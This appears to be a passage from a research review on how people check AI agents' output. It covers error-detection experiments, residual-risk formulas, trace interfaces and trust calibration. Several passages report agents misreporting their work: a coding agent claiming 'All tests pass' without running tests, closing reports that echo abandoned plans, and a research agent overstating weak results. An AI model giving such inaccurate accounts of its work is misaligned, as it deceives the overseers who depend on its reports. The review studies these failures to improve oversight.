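The largest gap came from a function that takes two lists and returns the items found in both, each listed once. As with the refund, the fault in the assertion appears only with an input that the reader has to think of, in this case a first list that contains a duplicate. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion requires two and would report an error in code that works. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

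Ten more programmers then talked through their reasoning aloud. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had usually worked out a counterexample, an input on which it would fail. But they mostly did this to confirm a suspicion they already had, and a plausible assertion raises little suspicion. Seven of the 12 responses that relied at least partly on intuition were wrong. In the main experiment, participants spent an average of 97 seconds on bad assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they rejected.

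Kaufman and colleagues found that comments in plain English made no overall difference to how accurately people judged the assertions next to them, although they had predicted that the comments would help. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged less accurately than they did with a complete comment and felt more confident than they did with no comment.

Programming experience did not predict accuracy, although more skilled people did better in the gym jobs. The difference may be because the gym jobs required people to repair the defect as well as notice it. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but we can't infer from this whether the remaining mistakes are easier to spot.

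### How much doubt remains after a clean check

The earlier calculation of residual uncertainty used an invented detection rate of 60%, but these experiments provide measured rates. If an agent with a 10% error rate produces 1,000 pieces of work, 100 will be faulty. A reader who catches 39% of errors will catch 39 of those and pass 61. If the reader raises no false alarms, all 900 correct pieces will also pass, so 61 of the 961 pieces that pass, or about 6.3%, will be wrong.

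The count of 61 in 961 is the earlier formula at work, with *e* at 10% and *d* at 39%:

*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*).

A fall from 10% to 6.3% is useful, but it is probably smaller than most people imagine when they say they have checked something. A reader who passes ten such pieces has a nearly even chance of letting at least one error through. To reduce the risk to 1% by checking alone, the reader would have to catch 91% of the errors.

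The average also covers very different cases. With the billing defect, where *d* was 75%, the remaining risk would be 2.7%. With the Conflicts defect it would be 9.2%, so the check would have barely reduced the risk. A reader who finds nothing wrong usually can't tell which case they are in.

The 39% also counts only repaired defects, but someone who notices a mistake in an email can stop the email without repairing it. Participants noticed the defect in 32 of the 71 cases (45%), and using that figure instead lowers the remaining risk to 5.8%.

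Real readers do raise false alarms. If they reject a share *f* of correct work, fewer good pieces pass, and the remaining risk becomes

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

For assertions, *d* is 49% and *f* is 26%. If one in ten is again wrong, an assertion that passes the check has a 7.1% chance of being wrong, compared with 5.4% if there were no false alarms. The reader would also reject about 235 correct assertions for every 49 faulty ones, so more than four out of five rejections would be mistaken. Each mistaken rejection could lead to a change that introduces an error.

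Experts in another field raised fewer false alarms but were no better at detecting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. If 10% of all ratings were wrong, 6.5% of those the experts accepted would be wrong. They caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so the errors they missed tended to be smaller. Wrong dates in emails may be different, because a date that is off by a day can do as much damage as one that is off by a month.

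### When errors are rare

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but people tend to find a smaller share of errors when there are fewer to find. Four of the agent's six first attempts at the gym jobs were wrong, and so were half of the assertions. People would soon stop using an agent that failed that often at work.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this effect in a hospital that screened women for breast cancer. Over nine months they added 100 test mammograms to the ordinary workload, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Still, only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. In ordinary work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 test cancers (30%). In the session, the six missed 12% of the same cancers, and all six found the same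 seven of the 15 missed earlier.

The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference. But older research on automation points the same way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire about people's tendency to stop monitoring machines, cites a study in which people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

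If rarity reduced detection in the gym jobs by the same proportion as in the clinic, *d* would drop from 39% to about 31%. Nobody has shown that it would, and reading code differs greatly from scanning an X-ray. Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the figure. The participants had a warning that the automatic checks were incomplete, which probably made them more careful than usual. But one of them admitted to making less effort because the jobs felt unimportant. A gym owner whose own members were paying the bills might have tried harder.

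The researchers also chose the defects, and a different six would have produced a different average. If a second job as easy as Billing had replaced Conflicts, participants would have fixed about half of the defects instead of 39%. Each job involved a single function, whereas a programmer at work may have to look through many files. The 39% is best treated as an example of how weak a sincere check can be, not as an estimate of what people catch in their own work.

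### A second pair of eyes

A second check helps less when both readers miss the same errors, as they often do. If two readers each caught 39% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 63%, and the remaining risk in the example would fall from 6.3% to 4.0%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that when a group of people all work on material in which the target is rare, their errors can become correlated, and a second opinion then adds less than it would if their misses were unrelated. Eleven of the 12 people who faced the Conflicts defect failed to fix it, so another reader from the same group would probably have failed too.

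Some of the participants asked the agent to check its own code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested how well that works with ten agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The agents almost always tried to check a finished solution without being asked, and about 93% of the errors their checks flagged were real. But many solutions were still wrong after checking, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they had correctly detected. An agent that misunderstood a requirement while writing the code may well misunderstand it again while checking.

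A separate AI reviewer looks more promising. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real software projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best. Its top five findings included 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was added to the project, and 64% of those that people found only afterwards. The 64% matters more here because human reviewers had missed those bugs. If a reviewer like this caught 64% of the errors that the human check missed in the example, the remaining risk would fall to about 2.4%.

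That calculation is optimistic because the test could include only bugs that somebody eventually found. A person also has to read the five findings and decide which are real. In the gym jobs, nine defects remained even though the participant had already produced evidence that could expose them.

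## Does seeing the agent's steps help?

The programmers in the gym experiment had to produce their own evidence that something was wrong, whereas an agent's trace already contains some evidence. In Magentic-UI, the trace includes the plan, steps, reasons and screenshots, along with summaries of groups of actions. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The trace ends with the final answer and a short account of how the agent reached it.

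Designers have good reason to expect that seeing an agent's steps will help, because many errors don't show in the final answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and searched in Highland Park instead. Nothing about the address it returned looked wrong, but its steps showed the wrong location. In terms of the earlier rule, a trace should lower *c*, because users need not repeat the whole search themselves, and raise *d*, because it exposes mistakes that users can't see in the answer.

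Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this expectation in three studies with 12 participants each. All the participants worked for one large technology firm and already knew something about agents, so they were probably better prepared than most people who use Muse or Dots.

### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once, because the researchers wanted to see how people check an agent when their attention is divided. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Although participants could step in or try again, the result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the tuna task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

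In the pizza failure, the trace was wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, read in the trace that three items were in the cart, and believed it, but the browser showed two. In most of the tuna failures, the agent reached a page where the appetizer heading was visible but did not scroll down to the recipes.

The aquarium task involved two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, who would visit four times a year. If we assume that the two-year-old gets in free, the saving is

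4 × (2*A* + *Y*) − *P*,

where *A* is the price of an adult day ticket, *Y* the price of a youth ticket and *P* the cost of the annual passes. In six of the attempts the agent could not find *Y*, so it guessed. Each dollar of error in that guess changes the answer by four dollars, and the answer still looks like a perfectly ordinary sum of money. Three of the six people affected noticed the guess. None of the three got to the right answer.

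*A* caused trouble too. Tickets cost different amounts on different days, and the three people who noticed this wanted different prices: the average, the highest and the weekend price. The aquarium also had separate prices for residents of Washington state, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

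Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and checked the trace only if something in the answer seemed odd. A guessed ticket price doesn't seem odd, so it gave them no reason to check. Others noticed a warning sign but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

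### Too long to read, too short to rely on

Most of the steps in an agent's trace aren't needed to check its answer. In the 96 web tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent took about 12 steps per task on average, and only three were needed to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, dead ends and repeated attempts. Labelling the steps took about 20 hours, or about 12 minutes per task, and few people will spend that long checking a task such as an apartment search.

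Participants in the first Magentic-UI study called the trace verbose and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back". Early users of *Plover* (2026), another system for supervising an agent on a screen, also felt overwhelmed by detailed steps and asked for higher-level summaries. Watching live can be hard too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the moving browser, and they often missed actions as a result. A software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) thought that following the agent too closely turned a person who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

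The obvious remedy is a summary, and agents already write one when they finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with logs of what coding agents had done, using 5,851 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

That low figure is not a fault in itself, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. Reports matched the log fairly well when agents kept to their plans. More worryingly, the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan it had abandoned. One agent reported "All tests pass" when, according to the log, it had only searched the text of the test files and had not run any tests.

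This comparison covers only coding agents, and it is coarse because a typical report contains only four claims. It also concerns the order of actions and does not show that the reported outcomes were usually false. Still, it suggests that closing reports describe the process least reliably when the agent has had to improvise.

### Three shorter displays

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues condensed the trace by hand into three versions. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short written justification with citations, where clicking a phrase showed the supporting screenshot. The third listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as a train search covering the right day. An assumption is a choice the agent made for itself, such as pricing a museum membership without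 guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged tasks that the agent had already finished. They could still open the original trace. They recognized 9 of 23 wrong outputs as wrong with the flowchart (39%), 12 with the citations (52%), and 15 with the list (65%). The list took longest, at almost nine minutes per task on average, compared with about six and a half for each of the others, although these times include thinking aloud.

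The ranking may partly reflect the tasks. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct output, so the errors shown with the list may have been easier to spot. The scoring also involved some judgement, because participants could answer that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for certain tasks. The participants' explanations of their decisions are more informative than the percentages.

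### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process seemed reasonable. "I think I could follow a similar process as it did," one wrote. They were comparing the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken. Some readers of long reasoning traces do the same. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), one participant began by asking whether the model's plan made sense.

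A flowchart of the agent's steps helps people catch errors when the agent has chosen the wrong steps. One participant noticed that the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. A flowchart doesn't help when the agent chooses the right steps but carries one out badly. In the tuna task, a flowchart that ran from the recipe site to the appetizers to a saved list would look the same whether the agent completed the search or never scrolled down, because condensing the steps removes that detail.

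Readers may also assume that a missing step was too obvious to mention, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) warns. The study tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that higher trust was associated with poorer detection of errors.

Visible evidence had a similar effect on the Magentic-UI participants. One accepted a wrong result because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that people tended to rate a chatbot's statements about data as more accurate when the statements had citations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the mere presence of citations among the things people mistake for accuracy. A citation is useful if somebody opens it and reads it critically, but several of the Magentic-UI participants didn't look at every screenshot behind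 a claim.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, and half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 also saw the model's reasoning trace. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. But their verdicts were right less often when they found it helpful (56% of the time, against 67%).

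Hiding the process did not solve the problem. In the second Magentic-UI study, one participant complained that the list of requirements left the context "very torn apart". People using the list went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The citation text sometimes reversed the order of the agent's steps, which bothered a participant who looked for early errors because they make everything after them unreliable. Looking for early errors is a sensible way to save effort. Someone who sees that the agent opened last year's price list at its second step doesn't need to check its addition at the ninth.

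Participants' rankings reflect the same conflict. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays by how well each one supported checking put the full trace first.

### A list connected to the trace

The third study combined the two approaches. The new interface kept the full trace and added the list of requirements and assumptions, a brief summary, highlights on the text and screenshots, and links to the websites. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant lines and screenshots.

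Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a version of the original one. Half of the outputs in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces this time, asked people to spend about five minutes on each task, and let them use the web freely.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
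| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence (1–7) when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence (1–7) when accepting a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results (the standard deviation), with a small correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. The standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds, so the gap is about 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after the correction. The value is negative (*g* = −0.65) because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

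The effect on accuracy was only 0.18. Correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 because people rejected good work two fewer times. They caught no more errors than before. For an agent with a 10% error rate, the earlier formula gives a remaining risk of 5.3% after a check with the original trace and 4.8% with the new interface.

The time saving (−0.65) is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no saving. Over all the tasks, including those that people misjudged, the average time fell by only 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29).

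People who missed an error were over a point more confident with the new interface than with the original trace, a large effect of 0.85. The interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the comparison rests on 11 answers per interface, so the true increase could be much smaller. With the original trace, people who accepted an output were less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05). With the new interface they were about equally confident in both cases, which is troubling because their lower confidence no longer served as a warning of errors.

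The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. "It just seems like it's 100% confident," one participant said of the tick. People also tended to check the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

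Neither interface helped much with information the agent had failed to look for. Every participant thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check whether particular facts were right, but had to trust that the search was complete.

### Do other designs do better?

Zhang and colleagues tried a different remedy, a system called HANSEL that picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's filters and search terms in place. The user can inspect the highlighted evidence and correct a wrong setting there. Fourteen people each did four tasks with HANSEL and another four with an ordinary chat interface that linked to sources. Both interfaces also showed the agent's steps.

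The results closely resemble those of the third Magentic-UI study. People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it, and average confidence across all tasks rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants reached the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants used the pages to investigate for themselves, while others mostly just checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

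These studies are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but they make it doubtful that an easier check is automatically a better one. If a display saves a user 40 seconds and the user spends them on something else, *c* falls and *d* does not change.

Plain steps can work well when there are few of them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, some with a planted error. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which gave a plan and then carried it out, they located 57% and wrongly reported errors in 19%. But the solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and participants didn't have to work out what an agent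 had done on a website. The result is better evidence for showing the relevant steps in full than for showing all 59 actions of a coding session.

An interface can also give people reasons to doubt the answer. Palod and colleagues showed one group arguments both for and against the AI's answer. That group accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw the answer alone. With about 25 people per group, the difference may be due to chance, but people who saw only arguments in favour accepted more wrong answers, 58%. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted 54% of wrong answers, the same as those who saw the answer alone, and 75% of right answers, up from 60%. Palod and colleagues say traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures show an increase only for correct answers.

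Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that better displays of finished work are the wrong goal. They built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that works in steps and shows the formula and data behind each step before continuing. An earlier prototype highlighted only the cells that changed, and four of its eight testers said this hid the logic behind the numbers. Sabouri and colleagues report that the 16 people in their main study found errors that a later review would have missed. PISTA changes both what people see and when they see it, so the benefit may not come from the display alone.

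### What counts as correct can change

All of these accuracy figures are based on a fixed right answer, but people in the first Magentic-UI study often changed what they wanted during the task. They added dishes after reading the menu or asked for a different file format. When a restaurant's website caused problems, one participant asked for a table comparing several vendors. A result may therefore fail the original request but satisfy the revised one, or the reverse.

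The researchers scored these attempts generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had specified something else. A stricter rule could only have raised the number of failures.

Those defaults can be arbitrary. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it used the Seattle Children's Museum's website, which lists all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed that the same family lived elsewhere when it used the aquarium's website, which has a box for residents to tick. The same thing happens in AssistantBench, the set of test questions from which the researchers took many of their tasks. The official answer to a question about shipping prices is for a parcel that isn't going to a home, because choosing a home address means ticking a box, so an answer marked correct may be wrong for the person who asked.

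A list of the agent's assumptions has a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Someone who reads that the agent assumed they were an out-of-state visitor knows immediately whether that is true, without opening any screenshots. Three participants in the third study disagreed with assumptions on the list and would have changed them.

However, the list helps only with the assumptions it includes, and two participants grew suspicious when it had few or none. The researchers wrote these lists themselves, but a commercial product would have to generate them automatically. A guessed youth price, which half of the affected users overlooked, could be missing from those lists too.

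## Do trust ratings match actual error rates?

People can be just as confident about an error they missed as about one they fixed, and a better interface can raise their confidence without helping them catch more errors. But a researcher can't tell from someone's confidence in a single job whether they trust an agent too much. The researcher needs the person's estimates for a series of jobs, along with the results of those jobs. The estimates can be wrong by being too high on average, or by being about as high for wrong outputs as for right ones.

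### Too high on average, or too much alike

In a hypothetical example, a user receives 20 outputs from an agent and estimates the chance that each one is correct. Every estimate is 98%, 90% or 82%, and 16 of the outputs turn out to be correct.

| Stated confidence | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 82% | 5 | 2 | 71% |

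The user's average confidence is 90%, but only 80% of the outputs are correct, so the user is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Average confidence is 90.5% for the correct outputs and 88% for the wrong ones, so the user can barely use it to decide which outputs to check.

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, which researchers often measure with the expected calibration error. They group the outputs by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are about 12, 7 and 11 points, and the weighted average is 10. The measure ignores whether confidence was too high or too low, so a user who was overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others could get the same score.

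Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong output in which the correct one has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The example has 16 correct outputs and 4 wrong ones, which make 64 pairs. The correct output has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and ties in 21, so the AUC is (28 + 10.5) / 64, or 0.60. If this user checked only the seven outputs rated 82%, they would look at two of the four wrong ones, compared with an average of 1.4 if they picked seven outputs at random.

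A user who learns about the overconfidence could subtract 10 points from every estimate. That would correct the average, but the outputs would stay in the same order and the AUC would still be 0.60. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a system that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. This system has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Calibration helps a user decide whether to delegate a kind of work, and discrimination helps them decide which outputs to check.

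Researchers can't test a 1-to-5 trust rating for calibration, but if they know which outputs were wrong, they can test it for discrimination, which depends only on the order of the ratings. Both tests need many outputs. An agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting four or more out of 20 outputs wrong, so the user in the example may just have been unlucky.

### Six everyday tasks

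*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared trust with results for 248 online participants. Each participant did six tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, in a simulation with no real money or bookings. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. People in a small pilot study had rated three tasks as riskier (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and three as less risky (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

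Of the four groups of participants, one could edit the agent's plan, one could correct its actions, one could do both, and one could do neither. For each task, participants answered yes or no on whether they trusted the plan, and then the execution, to produce a correct outcome. At the end they filled in a general trust questionnaire. The researchers also logged reliance, meaning whether participants who could step in let the agent's choice stand. A result counted as accurate if the agent's actions achieved what the task required, even with harmless extras such as a second flight search.

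Participants gave the agent about 3.5 out of 5 on the questionnaire's scales for competence and trust, and it achieved the right result 52% of the time. The yes-or-no answers allow a closer comparison. These are the figures for the 63 people who could not change anything:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
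| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, even though success rates ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%. On average, 86% of this group trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a good one.

He and colleagues report that trust in plans was calibrated in 50% of cases across all groups. But they asked participants about the outcome and scored their trust against the quality of the plan. They therefore counted people as mistaken for doubting the plan for Japan, even though the trip nearly always went wrong, and for trusting the card payment plan, even though it usually worked. A person who trusted every unedited plan would also have scored 50%. The three riskier tasks were also the ones with flawed plans, so the experiment can't show whether risk affects how well people judge.

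The flawed plans misled people because they described the tasks well. The currency plan covered both transactions the user wanted, buying euros and selling dollars, with sub-steps to confirm that each had succeeded. But it put both under one main step, and the agent performed only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. To notice the problem, a participant had to remember that rule from the tutorial and apply it to a plan that looked complete. The repair plan ended with the sensible step of telling the user the reservation number, but the agent had no action for that and requested the repair a second time. One participant wrote that they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

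Seeing the execution helped somewhat. In the group that could not change anything, 89% trusted the plan for the currency task and 52% trusted its execution, but every result they saw was missing a transaction. For the trip to Japan, the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and at least 57% of the group trusted a wrong result.

Being involved in planning a task or carrying it out made people less confident about that stage, but it did not bring their trust closer to the results. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did so at least once. Editing plans raised success at currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also spoiled good plans, lowering success at setting alarms from 89–95% to 75–82%. Among people who could not edit the plan, those who could correct actions got the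 Japan trip right 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could not. Overall success was between 47% and 56% in all four groups.

The general trust questionnaire may have measured participants' general readiness to trust such systems more than it measured the agent. Scores on its trust scale had a correlation of 0.70 with that readiness (1 would be a perfect match), but the readiness had almost no correlation (0.01) with how often participants got the right result. People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, yet their trust in its execution matched the results slightly less well.

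GPT-3.5 is far behind the agents people use now, so the success rates are out of date. People may still judge a plan by how complete it looks, since newer models write even more convincing plans.

### Trust with no error rate to compare

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers write systematic reviews, which use a documented method to survey all the research on a question. The tool has three compulsory checkpoints, where the user approves the search strategy, selects the papers and validates the final report. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

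The average answer was 3.02 out of 5. Twenty-two people (35%) answered 4 or 5, 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that those who answered 4 or 5 would accept the tool's summaries unchecked. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone checked.

They also call this a calibration problem, but the study can't establish that because it has no error rate to compare with the ratings. If 1% of the summaries contained a mistake, the 22 might be sensible and the 19 too cautious. If 30% did, the 22 would be too trusting. The study does give a reason to doubt that the ratings reflect careful assessment. People who trusted the unchecked output more also tended to expect the tool to save more time (correlation 0.30), although nobody had completed a review with it. Both answers may partly reflect a general liking for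 AI.

People's ratings of an AI depend on the kind of mistakes they see it make as well as the number. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports average ratings of 95 for a system that detected everyone, 66 for one whose misses were plausible, and 54 for one whose misses were implausible. Judging implausible mistakes more harshly can be sensible, since they may be a sign of worse to come. For someone checking emails, though, plausible mistakes are often more dangerous because they are easier to overlook.

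### What models know and what readers can tell

A language model's internal calculations contain information about whether its answer is right, but much of that information is missing from the text people read. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used experiments with 301 people to measure how much is missing. Participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Google's PaLM 2, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which participants did not see.

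The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, about the same as the user in the invented example. These people were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them discriminate between the model's right and wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were much less confident when the model said "I am not sure" than when it said "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. They had a better idea of when the model was wrong, but they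 didn't know the right answer, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

These people were guessing from the text, since most had no expert knowledge of the subjects and those with the short-answer questions were told not to look anything up. The researchers also chose unusually hard questions, which the models got right only 50% to 63% of the time. The experiment is therefore a good test of what people can learn from an answer's wording, but not of what they can learn by checking it. A user who skims an agent's closing report without checking the work also judges mostly from the text.

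### What a single success rate hides

Two agents with the same error rate can need very different supervision. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that users also need to know whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task (consistency) and whether its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail (predictability).

They measure consistency by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 12 of 20 tasks and always fails at the other eight has a success rate of 60% and a consistency of 1, because *p* is either 1 or 0 for every task. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of the 20 tasks has the same success rate, but its consistency is only (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04.

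The first agent's user can find out which eight tasks it fails at and stop delegating them. The second agent's user can't rule out tasks this way, because the agent may get a report right one Monday and wrong the next. If they test the agent twice on a task, it will succeed both times in 36% of cases, and they may conclude that the task is safe to leave unchecked.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used GAIA, a set of research tasks involving web browsing and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The newer models were much more accurate but still only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covered only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, so other agents may behave differently.

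After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration, or how closely the ratings matched actual success rates, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. An agent's ratings may therefore roughly match how often it succeeds without showing which of its answers are wrong.

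The measured error rate can also be wrong. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults such as incorrect official answers. When Rabanser and colleagues excluded these tasks, the agents' calibration looked much better. An agent that confidently and correctly solved a faulty task would have counted as overconfident. Likewise, people who rightly trust an agent could appear to trust it too much if the answer key is wrong.

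### Can agents tell when they have failed?

Agents often report success that they haven't achieved. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents doing AI research, describes an agent that said its work was in a "strong state" when it was scoring about 17 and the existing method it had to beat scored 3,395. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 237 cases (3.6%) in which users reported an agent expressing more certainty than was justified. This count leaves out any cases that users didn't notice.

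In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked the model behind each agent to estimate the chance that the finished code was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
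| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates barely distinguished good code from bad. Newer models have since replaced them. The three would probably have looked less overconfident on easier tasks, because they would have succeeded more often. The low AUCs are harder to dismiss, although the margin of error is wide with only 100 tasks.

The models tended to distinguish success from failure slightly better before any code existed, with AUCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. The differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour et al. suggest that plausible code raises a model's confidence in a way that the task alone does not. Participants in the study by He et al. had much the same trouble with plausible plans.

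Prompting the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. In one case, a programmer wanted a library catalogue to show an extra identifier, but the code for this failed. A model that simply reviewed the code gave it an 85% chance of being right. When prompted to look for bugs, the model found that another part of the program would leave the identifier out of the results, and it lowered its estimate to 25%.

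But a model that becomes less confident doesn't always get better at telling good code from bad. When told to find bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about 11 points for good code and 12 for bad code. Like the user in the first example subtracting 10 points from everything, this improves calibration but not discrimination. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good code and 16 for bad, and its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though this too could be chance.

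Asking several models may not help either. For 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction before any work began about whether an agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

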